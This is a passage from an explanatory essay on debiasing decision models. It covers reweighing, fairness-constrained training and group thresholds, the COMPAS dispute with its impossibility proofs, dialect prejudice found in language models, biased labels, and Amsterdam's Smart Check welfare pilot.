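2. Add a surcharge for selecting people from the group that the model selects too often, and a discount for selecting people from the other group.
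3. Train again with the new costs, measure the gap again, and adjust the prices.
4. Repeat until further changes bring almost no gain, then keep the whole series of models and draw one at random for each decision.

The surcharge and discount must balance after weighting by group size. If group A is 60 per cent of the population and group B 40 per cent, a surcharge of 0.10 for A goes with a discount of 0.15 for B. If the penalty for an ordinary mistake is 1, selecting someone from group A lowers the expected penalty only if their chance of a positive label exceeds 55 per cent. For group B, the threshold is 42.5 per cent. If group membership is among the model's inputs, the result is a different threshold for each group. If it is not, the model can only approximate this through inputs that correlate with group, such as postcode, and some members of group B who live outside the postcodes associated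 with their group will gain nothing.

An organisation can use such a model without asking anyone's race or sex at the time of the decision, though training the model requires that information. The developer can also choose how much disparity to allow. Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, covering income, reoffending, bar exam results and Dutch occupations. Almost every technique they compared removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy. Errors rose most, in relative terms, on the Dutch data. Reweighing preserved accuracy but often left a substantial disparity.

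Accuracy in such tests means agreement with the recorded labels. If those labels are biased, a fairness constraint can make a model more accurate about the world while lowering its measured accuracy. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves that this happens under certain conditions, and this result is the best argument for constrained training.

In a small example, an employer tests 600 people from group A and 300 from group B, and half of each group passes. Two thirds of those who pass are suitable for the job, as are one third of those who fail. Assessors record suitability correctly for group A, but mark a random half of the suitable people in group B as unsuitable.

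| | Truly suitable | Truly unsuitable | Recorded as suitable | Recorded as unsuitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, passed | 200 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Group A, failed | 100 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Group B, passed | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Group B, failed | 50 | 100 | 25 | 125 |

A model trained in the ordinary way accepts the people in group A who passed. It rejects all 300 people in group B because, according to the records, rejecting everyone produces only 75 mistakes, while accepting those who passed produces 125 (100 + 25).

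An equal opportunity constraint requires equal true positive rates and sets no condition on false positives. Accepting everyone who passed satisfies it, because this selects two thirds of the people recorded as suitable in each group (200 of 300 and 50 of 75). Rejecting all of group B would satisfy it only if the employer also rejected all of group A, which produces more mistakes. The constrained model therefore accepts everyone who passed. This raises the number of mistakes measured against the records from 275 to 325, but lowers the number of actual mistakes from 350 to 300.

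Equalised odds, a stricter constraint, would have ruled out the model that is best in reality, because the assessors' errors raise group B's apparent false positive rate in the biased data to 44 per cent, compared with 33 per cent in group A.

The proof needs strong conditions. The groups must have equal true base rates, the best model must make errors equally often in both, group A must be large enough, and the labels must not be too noisy. Suitable people must also be mislabelled at random. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) extends the result to other data distributions, provided that the best available model is fair and robust. St George's would not have met the condition of random mislabelling. A fixed deduction of 15 points denies an interview to a borderline applicant but not to an outstanding one, so the errors cluster near the cutoff.

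### Adjusting the outputs

The last stage at which to intervene is after training. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) take a finished score and choose a separate threshold for each group. For equal opportunity, a lender picks a target, such as approving 80 per cent of the people in each group who would repay. It then uses past data to find the score that 80 per cent of each group's repayers exceeded. The lender compares the thresholds for different targets and keeps the most profitable pair.

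Equalised odds is harder to achieve, because the false positive rates have to match too. Suppose that approving 80 per cent of repayers means approving 20 per cent of defaulters in group A, but 40 per cent in group B, where the score is less accurate. There may be no pair of simple thresholds that gives both groups the same two rates. In that case, the lender has to decide some group A applications by lottery, which lowers the accuracy for group A to match group B's.

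Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 to calculate what each rule would cost, with race as the protected characteristic. They defined default as falling at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months, and assumed that a loan was profitable if the borrower had at least an 82 per cent chance of not defaulting.

| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
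|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | 69.8% |

With one score threshold for everyone, Black people who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than white people who would have repaid. Equal opportunity removed that difference and reduced profit by about 7 per cent. Hardt and colleagues also argue that equal opportunity rightly shifts the burden of poor predictions to the lender, which loses money but can pay for better data. Otherwise, when a score predicts poorly for a small group, creditworthy members of that group usually bear the consequences.

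Agarwal and colleagues found that thresholds removed disparities reliably but sometimes caused more errors than constrained training. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, traced such findings to unequal comparisons. Some rival methods had started from a better underlying model, and many reached only approximate equality, while thresholds had to achieve exact equality. Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models on six datasets, most of them from the US census. They removed each debiased model's constraint to measure the accuracy of its scores, then applied group thresholds to the most accurate scores. At every level of disparity, the result matched or beat every other method they tested. This is a strong reason for developers who want equal error rates on tabular data to choose thresholds, the simplest technique. The experiments did not cover text or images.

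Thresholds can also be set to equalise other statistics. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) uses similar credit data to equalise the share of approved borrowers who repay. That share was 91 per cent for white borrowers and 79 per cent for Black borrowers before the change, and 91 per cent for both afterwards, while accuracy fell from 88.2 to 86.8 per cent. The method also equalised the share of refused applicants who would have repaid, but by raising it for both groups, from 20 per cent for white applicants and 13 per cent for Black applicants to 23 per cent.

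Group thresholds require the organisation to know each applicant's group when it decides, and to treat the groups differently, which may be unlawful. They also depend entirely on the labels. Hardt and colleagues warn that these recorded outcomes may be unreliable or biased, and advise using their method only when better inputs and more data are no longer available. If police records overstate offending in one district, the thresholds will equalise error rates measured against the overstated figures.

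### Word vectors that kept their gender

Models that process language learn from text written for other purposes, which often has no column for race or sex to reweigh. An early debiasing attempt dealt with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words, arranged so that words from similar contexts have similar lists. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in 2016 that vectors trained on news articles completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

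Their remedy was geometric. Subtracting the vector for "she" from the vector for "he" gives a direction, and the position of any other word along it measures that word's gender bias:

bias(w) = w · (he − she)

One debiasing method for word embeddings calculated a gender direction from ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he". For every word that should be neutral, such as "nurse", it then set the component along that direction to zero. Afterwards "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he".

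Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that debiasing the word vectors had achieved little. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original vectors and used a program to sort the debiased versions into two clusters by similarity alone. The clusters matched the words' original gender bias 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent before debiasing. They then trained a classifier on 1,000 debiased words and tested whether it could predict the original bias of 4,000 others. It was right 88.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With a second debiasing method, which tried to confine gender to one number in each vector during training, the classifier was right 96.5 per cent of the time.

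This happened because debiasing changed each word's relation to "he" and "she" but left most of its relations to other words alone, so "nurse" was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gender information survived, as it does when someone deletes sex from a hiring file but leaves in the applicant's hobby. Gonen and Goldberg showed that a CV-screening model could still pick up gender from debiased vectors, but they tested words rather than decisions, so they did not measure how often a model would do so.

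### Language models and dialect

Large language models have since replaced fixed word vectors in most uses, and their developers rely on other remedies. One is training with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the preferred answers more likely. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training removes racial prejudice or only its open expression.

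The researchers adapted a sociolinguistic technique in which listeners judge speakers of different dialects. They gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, texts in African American English and in standard American English, and measured the probabilities the models assigned to different descriptions of the speaker. None of the texts mentioned race, and many came in pairs with the same meaning, such as one that began "I be so happy" and one that began "I am so happy".

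When prompted directly about African Americans, GPT-4 produced words such as "passionate", "intelligent" and "ambitious". For speakers of African American English, its top words included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". The models tested also matched these speakers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where a text by the defendant was the only evidence, the models returned guilty verdicts for 68.7 per cent of African American English speakers and 62.1 per cent of other defendants. In murder cases, they selected the death penalty for 27.7 per cent of African American English speakers and 22.8 per cent of other defendants.

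Hofmann and colleagues estimated the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which was trained without it, with its successor GPT-3.5. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the models' words about African Americans rose from −0.22 to 1.05. For words about speakers of African American English, it rose only from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be chance. The two models may differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive evidence about the training method. Larger models also showed more prejudice against the dialect than smaller ones, though they understood it better.

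All of these models are now old, but newer ones show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about matched texts in the two dialects. All 19 were less likely to call the writer hireable when the text was in African American English. The gap averaged 30 percentage points and was statistically significant for 14 of the models. The gap for "professional" tone was larger, at 77 points, but that question partly asks about style, so the answers on hireability are the clearer sign of prejudice.

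Törnberg also tested names and found the opposite. All 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than people with typically white names in otherwise identical texts, by 3 points on average. Yet 18 of the 19 also rated the people with typically Black names as less self-disciplined. Törnberg suggests that developers trained away the bias that is easiest to check and overcorrected, but this is a guess, because he did not compare models before and after such training. An auditor who only swapped names on CVs would have missed the prejudice against the dialect. Models released since March 2026 may behave differently.

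Two other recent papers qualify the contrast Hofmann and colleagues drew between open and hidden prejudice. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that models, including GPT-5 Mini, associated dialect speakers with being uneducated, and did so more strongly when the prompt stated that the person spoke a dialect. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found that naming African American English often made a model's ratings more biased. Hofmann and colleagues named the racial group, not the dialect, so these results do not directly contradict theirs. They do suggest that developers have made models avoid open prejudice about race but not about dialect, even when the prompt names the dialect.

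Kondapally and colleagues used three models, LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4, to rate tweets on 12 traits such as intelligence and politeness. The bias was generally larger when a model saw both versions of a tweet side by side than when it rated them separately. In DeepSeek-V3 the average effect grew by about half, although other versions of LLaMA did not consistently show an increase. Ranking job applicants with a model is closer to the side-by-side setting, so tests on one text at a time may understate the bias.

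They also tried to remove the bias from LLaMA-3.1-8B by training it to give the African American English version of each tweet the same scores it had given the standard English version. After training, the gap between the dialects shrank for half of the 12 traits when the model rated tweets separately, but when it compared them side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for the other eight. Instructing the model to rate both dialects fairly reduced the bias in side-by-side comparisons, but the effect varied with the wording of the instruction and between runs.

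## What statistics alone cannot decide

Anyone debiasing a model must first choose which statistic to equalise. In 2016, a dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, drew wide attention to how much depends on that choice.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10. ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Officials there used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters matched the scores to criminal records and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They treated any score of 5 or more as higher risk.

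| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Lower risk, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Lower risk, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| Everyone | 3,696 | 2,454 |

Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of Black defendants (805 of 1,795) as higher risk, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants (349 of 1,488). Among those whom police later rearrested, it had rated 48 per cent of white defendants as low risk, compared with 28 per cent of Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

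Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, rejected this conclusion "unequivocally" in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*. It relied on a different fraction from the same table. Among defendants rated higher risk, police rearrested 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants, so the rating implied roughly the same likelihood of rearrest for both groups. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also defended the tool in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, and found it well calibrated. ProPublica replied that it had reported the similar rearrest rates itself, and that it objected to how the wrong predictions were distributed between the two groups.

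Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, later found a data-processing mistake that had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting it changes the share of higher-risk defendants who reoffend but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that no tool could meet both sides' demands at once in Broward County. Her proof uses a group's base rate (p), true positive rate (TPR), false positive rate (FPR) and positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the outcome.

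In a group of N people, pN have the outcome, and the model correctly flags TPR × pN of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of people wrongly flagged, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. For example, suppose a model has a PPV of 0.8 and a TPR of 0.6 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people have the outcome. The model flags 300 of them and 75 of the other 500, a false positive rate of 15 per cent. In the second group, the base rate is 0.2, so 200 people have the outcome. The model flags 120 of them and 30 of the other 800, a false positive rate of 3.75 per cent.

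In ProPublica's data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants were rearrested. At those rates, even if COMPAS had had the same positive predictive value (PPV) and true positive rate for both groups, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been 1.63 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.91. Chouldechova also calculated that equalising the false positive rates while holding the PPV at the white defendants' 59 per cent would have required COMPAS to miss about 70 per cent of the Black defendants who were rearrested, instead of 28 per cent.

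Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate probabilities. They wanted a score to be calibrated in each group, and also wanted people with the same outcome to get the same average score whichever group they belonged to. Let y be the average score of people who have the outcome and x the average score of people who do not. If a score is calibrated, ten people who each score 0.3 will include about three with the outcome, so a group's scores add up to the number of its members who have it. Dividing by the size of the group gives

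(1 − p)x + py = p

Suppose a model's risk scores are calibrated, so each group's average score equals its base rate, and people who go on to have the outcome score 0.7 on average. People who don't have the outcome must then average 0.3 in a group with a base rate of 0.5, but 0.075 in a group with a base rate of 0.2. A calibrated model can give both groups the same two averages only if their base rates are equal or it predicts perfectly, scoring everyone who has the outcome 1 and everyone else 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a model can come close to meeting all these conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. The result applies to judges' estimates as much as to a program's.

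Statistical parity also conflicts with equal error rates when base rates differ. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) examines this conflict. A model with a true positive rate of 60 per cent and a false positive rate of 15 per cent in both groups would flag 37.5 per cent of a group with a base rate of 0.5, but only 24 per cent of one with a base rate of 0.2. Removing information about group from the inputs does not solve the problem. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that when base rates differ, removing this information both overall and among people with the same outcome leaves inputs that cannot predict the outcome.

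### Which errors matter most

These proofs show that an organisation must give up at least one fairness criterion, but not which one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests choosing based on how people will use the prediction. For a screening test that leads to further review, equal false negative rates may matter most. When a court decides whom to detain, a false positive means detaining someone who would not have offended, which is a reason to equalise false positive rates. A doctor who applies one threshold to every patient needs a calibrated score.

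Chouldechova calculated how unequal false positive rates could affect sentencing. If every defendant rated higher risk gets the longer of two sentences and everyone else gets the shorter one, the average difference between Black and white defendants who do not reoffend is the difference between the sentences multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the sentences were 12 months and zero, Black defendants who did not reoffend would get an average of 5.4 months and white defendants 2.8, based on ProPublica's figures. Criminal history does not fully explain the difference in false positive rates. Among defendants who were not rearrested, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

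A false positive would matter less if a high score led to help with staying out of trouble, which is the purpose of a similar tool in the US federal courts. So the same error rates could be acceptable in one court but not in another.

### Two explanations for the same records

The calculations so far take the base rates as given. COMPAS was supposed to predict reoffending, but ProPublica and Northpointe could only measure rearrests. Chouldechova pointed out that in 2015 US police cleared only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. Some defendants recorded as not rearrested had probably reoffended without being caught. If police catch offenders from one group more often, both the base rates and the error rates will be misleading. A tool can therefore be fair as a predictor of rearrest but unfair as a predictor of reoffending, a problem that *More Data Can Lead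 Us Astray* (2022) discusses.

In a simple hiring example, groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, 500 of whom are qualified. Past assessors recorded all 500 as qualified in group A but only 300 in group B. A model that reproduces these records passes a test for equal true positive rates, because it identifies everyone recorded as qualified in both groups. It still misses 200 of group B's 500 qualified applicants.

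But the same records could also have arisen if the assessors were accurate and worse schools had left group B with only 300 qualified applicants.

| | Group A | Group B, if assessors were biased | Group B, if schooling was unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly qualified | 500 | 500 | 300 |
| Recorded as qualified | 500 | 300 | 300 |
| Accepted by the model | 500 | 300 | 300 |
| True positive rate, measured against the records | 100% | 100% | 100% |
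| Actual true positive rate | 100% | 60% | 100% |

An employer has only the second and third rows, which are the same under both explanations, so any test based on them gives the same result. Kuhlman, Jackson and Chunara note in *No computation without representation* (2020) that most fairness criteria use only a person's group, the outcome and the prediction. These criteria leave out the circumstances that produced the outcome.

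The remedies differ, however. If the assessors were biased, the employer should find the 200 people they overlooked and consider them for jobs. If schooling was unequal, those 200 people cannot yet do the work, and the remedy is training or, earlier in life, better schools. Hiring them before they have the skills could set them up to fail. If they were already qualified, sending them on a training course would insult them again. Both causes may also contribute. For example, Group B might have 400 qualified applicants, with schooling responsible for half of the gap in the records and the assessors for the other half.

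Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels show that the measured gap can be misleading. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that biased labels harmed fairness considerably more than having too few records from the disadvantaged group. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested models that outline objects in pictures. When corruption in one dataset increased from 50 to 75 per cent, the gap measured against the corrupted labels fell from 11.4 to 10.0 per cent, but the gap measured against the correct labels rose from 5.5 to 17.0 per cent. A developer with only the corrupted labels would have thought the model was becoming fairer.

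### The assumption an analyst has to make

In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) argue that many disputes about fairness measures are really about how the records relate to the people they describe. They distinguish the qualities a decision should depend on (the construct space) from the measurements that stand in for those qualities (the observed space). For example, a college might want students with perseverance but have only a questionnaire score.

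Nobody can directly see the construct space, the real qualities that measurements are meant to capture, so an analyst has to assume something about it. One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements closely reflect those qualities. Another, "we're all equal", is that the groups are alike in the qualities that matter, so any large difference in the measurements comes from how people were measured or treated.

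With the hiring records above, an analyst who makes the first assumption will accept 300 people from group B and 500 from group A, while one who makes the second will want equal numbers from each. Friedler and colleagues prove that either approach can achieve its aim if its assumption holds. But equalising the groups' results when their abilities differ is unfair to the more able group, and taking biased measurements at face value carries the bias into the decisions.

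"We're all equal" can also be a moral claim. A college may accept that one group is less well prepared and still decide not to hold this against its members, because they did not choose their neighbourhood schools. Friedler and colleagues point out that the mathematics is the same either way. However, a test of ability could refute only the factual claim. They connect the choice between treating groups as equal and accepting measured differences to timing. A college that wants to reward achievement at the time of application might accept exam results as they are, while one that cares about potential at birth has more reason to treat the groups as equal.

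Their framework offers two clear assumptions, but both are false in the mixed case, where group B has 400 qualified applicants. They acknowledge that biased measurement can exaggerate a real difference. They also link "what you see is what you get" to treating similar individuals alike, and "we're all equal" to equalising results between groups. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) objects that the distinction between individuals and groups is not the important one, since equal calibration compares groups yet fits "what you see is what you get". Even so, an assumption is necessary wherever the true quality is hidden. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) makes this point about reoffending, which researchers usually cannot measure separately from arrests.

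### When a constraint can correct the records

The best technical reply is that an analyst who knows enough about the errors can sometimes correct for them without collecting new data. Blum and Stangl proved this for the equal opportunity constraint. Among other conditions, their proof requires that the groups have equal true base rates, which rules out the schooling explanation from the start, and that the assessors overlooked qualified people at random.

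Adding a test result to the hiring example shows why these conditions matter. Suppose that in each group 500 applicants have strong results, of whom 400 are qualified, and 500 have weak results, of whom 100 are qualified. Each group then has 500 qualified people. The assessors overlook 40 per cent of group B's qualified people at random, so the file records 240 qualified people with strong results and 60 with weak ones, or 300 in all.

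As in the earlier example of the constraint, an ordinary model that uses group and test result rejects everyone in group B, while the constrained model accepts everyone in either group who has a strong result.

| | Ordinary model | Model with the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes measured against the records | 500 | 520 |
| Actual mistakes, if assessors overlooked people at random | 700 | 400 |
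| Actual mistakes, if schooling was unequal and the records are correct | 500 | 520 |

The constraint prevents 300 mistakes if the assessors were biased, but adds 20 if schooling was unequal. Even then, some people would prefer the constraint because it accepts 240 qualified people from group B whom the ordinary model rejects, although it also accepts 260 who are not qualified.

The benefit also depends on how well the test predicts. In this example, the test is wrong about 20 per cent of applicants. By Blum and Stangl's formula, the constraint would stop working if its error rate were above 37.5 per cent.

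If the assessors' mistakes follow a pattern, the constraint may have no effect. The 200 overlooked people might all have attended colleges that the assessors looked down on. A model given each applicant's college and otherwise good information could learn to accept the 300 recorded as qualified and reject the other 200. Measured against the records, its true positive rate would be 100 per cent in both groups, so the model would already satisfy the constraint.

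Other corrections fail more easily. Blum and Stangl show that reweighing can repair random labelling errors, but can fail if people are also missing from the file. In one of their examples, a quarter of group B is qualified, which would be 100 people out of 400. Two thirds of the 300 unqualified people never enter the file, and assessors mislabel half of the qualified ones. The file then has 200 people, 50 of them recorded as qualified. That is still a quarter, so reweighing changes nothing. Requiring equal opportunity can still recover the best model in this case if group A is large enough and the inputs predict well enough. Requiring statistical parity during training fails under both kinds of bias.

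### Checking the records against something else

Independent measurements can sometimes show which explanation is right. At the hospital that used medical costs as a label for illness, researchers could compare the scores with diagnoses and laboratory results. An employer could give a paid work trial to 100 people chosen at random from the 700 in group B whom the assessors had marked as unqualified. If the assessors had overlooked 200 qualified people, about 29 of the 100 should succeed. If schooling explained the whole gap, almost none should, and if each cause explained half of it, about 14 should.

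A trial like this does not need to cover everyone. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) describes how to estimate the bias in labels using a small subset of people who have both a biased and an unbiased label, or to set the error rates from expert knowledge. But the second measurement must not have the same faults as the first. If the same assessors judged the work trial, a low success rate would show very little. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports a hiring study by Sariola and colleagues in which resampled data appeared to reach parity on the usual measures, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10 per cent.

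The check must also include people whom the organisation turned away, which is often expensive or impossible. A lender would have to give loans to some applicants it expected to default, and a court would have to release some defendants it wanted to detain. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) studies predicting the missing outcomes with a second model instead. The resulting measure of fairness depends partly on that model's errors.

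Existing data can help if they include a trustworthy measure of qualifications. Ferrara proposes testing whether a ranking still depends on people's group after accounting for features relevant to the task, such as education. The test could reveal assessors who marked down equally educated applicants from group B. It works only if the qualifications mean the same thing in both groups. Friedler and colleagues cite evidence that some verbal questions in the SAT, an American college entrance exam, worked differently for African American students.

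Where no independent measurement exists, an analyst can still estimate how wrong the labels would have to be to change the conclusion. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) presents a method for doing this with tools that predict reoffending from arrests. In tests on two real criminal justice datasets, even small biases in the labels could cast doubt on a conclusion about fairness. Such an analysis can keep a court from relying on a result that a modest difference in policing would overturn, although it does not reveal the true offending rates.

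Even a successful check of the facts does not decide who should bear the consequences of unequal schooling. Under European Union law, differences in education can justify a selection procedure that disadvantages a protected group, even if past discrimination helped cause those differences, according to *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024). An employer that wants to compensate by favouring the group faces strict limits. For example, the EU's Court of Justice rejected a university policy that allowed a sufficiently qualified woman to be hired over a better-qualified man. Weerts and colleagues argue that correcting a biased measurement should often count as preventing discrimination rather than favouring a group. Whether a disparity comes from biased measurement or unequal schooling can therefore also affect which remedies are lawful.

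## Debiased systems tested in Amsterdam, in hiring and at an Ontario college

Most evidence about debiasing comes from benchmark datasets, where nobody's benefits or job prospects depend on the outcome. Amsterdam tested a debiased model on real welfare applicants and let journalists examine the results.

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Caseworkers in Amsterdam check welfare applications and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes how the city began designing a model, Smart Check, in 2019 to take over the caseworkers' first screening. Officials wanted to investigate fewer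 people and find errors in a larger share of them. They also wanted to avoid repeating the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch authorities, using an algorithm, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out nationality, gender, age and postcodes. It chose an explainable boosting machine, whose predictions are relatively easy to explain, and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, each labeled by whether the case had been "investigation-worthy". The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

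The city chose the false positive share as its measure of fairness. Officials reasoned that needless investigations are a burden that every group should bear equally.

In 2022 the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports later obtained the code and had the city run tests on its behalf. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

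| | Dutch nationals | Other nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against foreign nationals in the first three rows and against Dutch nationals in the last. The figures also imply that reviewers had labelled 47 per cent of Dutch nationals' applications and 60 per cent of foreign nationals' applications as worth investigating. With base rates that far apart, equal false positive shares would still leave honest foreign nationals more likely to be wrongly flagged than honest Dutch nationals.

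The gap was wider when the city compared Western with non-Western nationalities. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before automating a decision. The caseworkers' mistakes were also uneven, but in the opposite direction, with women wrongly flagged more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than foreigners.

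The caseworkers' bias may have helped to produce the opposite bias in the model. Suppose 1,000 Dutch nationals and 1,000 foreigners apply, and 60 in each group have made a serious error. Caseworkers send all 120 to the investigators, along with 68 Dutch nationals and 40 foreigners who have done nothing wrong. The investigation file contains 128 Dutch nationals, 47 per cent of whom made an error, and 100 foreigners, 60 per cent of whom did. A model trained on this file could learn to rate foreigners as the greater risk, although the two groups made errors equally often. Amsterdam's figures are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it.

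### Reweighing and the pilot

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data by nationality. It gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less among the cases worth investigating, and did the reverse among the other cases. It did not correct for gender or any other characteristic. Afterwards, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal. In internal tests, the model was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved a closer look.

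Other gaps remained or grew. The model still wrongly flagged men more often than women. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and everyone else widened, which the city missed because it had not checked parents. The gap between Dutch and foreign nationals in the share of flags that were wrong also widened. The city could not have closed every gap at once, but Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling such trade-offs unavoidable. Narrowing one gap does not always widen another, and here the gap in false positive rates by nationality narrowed as well.

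The city went ahead with a live pilot in 2023, although its Participation Council, which represented benefit recipients, had asked it to stop. The city's own records agree that the pilot began in April, but Openresearch.amsterdam, its research platform, says it ended in August, while the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry says July. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August. Its *The Limits of Ethical AI* also dates the end of the project to autumn 2024, apparently by mistake, since the other accounts agree that the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped it in November 2023.

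During the pilot the model screened nearly 1,600 applications, and a flag could now lead to a real investigation. The bias had reversed, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch nationals more often than foreigners, and women 22 per cent more often than men.

Accounts differ on how well the model performed otherwise. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased, while the chance of an investigation uncovering a problem hardly changed. According to Openresearch.amsterdam's summary, the city concluded in its final evaluation that the model seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

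It is also unclear what the city could compare the model with. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, but Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing the same applications. According to the Algorithm Register entry, an enforcement employee checked each flag before an investigation began, which may explain the discrepancy. That check would show which flags were wrong, but not whom caseworkers would have flagged without the model.

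### Why the bias may have reversed

Lighthouse Reports blames the excess of flags on a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of people. A model trained on that mix will overestimate risk among ordinary applicants. Suppose exactly half of the training cases were worth investigating, the true rate among applicants was 7 per cent, and nothing else differed. A score of 0.56 would then correspond to a real probability of about 9 per cent (the odds, 0.56/0.44, multiplied by 7/93), so the model would have flagged people who were very unlikely to need investigating. Raising the threshold would have fixed that, but it would not necessarily have changed which groups suffered most of the mistakes.

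Alternatively, reweighing may have overcorrected and shifted errors from foreigners onto Dutch nationals. The gender gap suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. The city never corrected for gender, and after reweighing by nationality, the model was still biased against men when tested on the earlier applications. In the pilot it was biased against women instead, so something else had probably changed between the two tests.

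Differences in labelling may explain the change. Amsterdam admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If the staff who checked flags in 2023 judged applications differently from the experts who re-examined the earlier ones, the measured gaps could have changed even if the model made the same kinds of mistakes. The applicants of 2023 may also have differed from those of 2021 and 2022.

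Chance could also explain the gap, because 1,600 applications is a small number for comparing groups. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men, a rate 22 per cent higher for women would mean about 98 women wrongly flagged, against 80 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the men, chance would produce the same relative gap or a larger one only about one time in 30.

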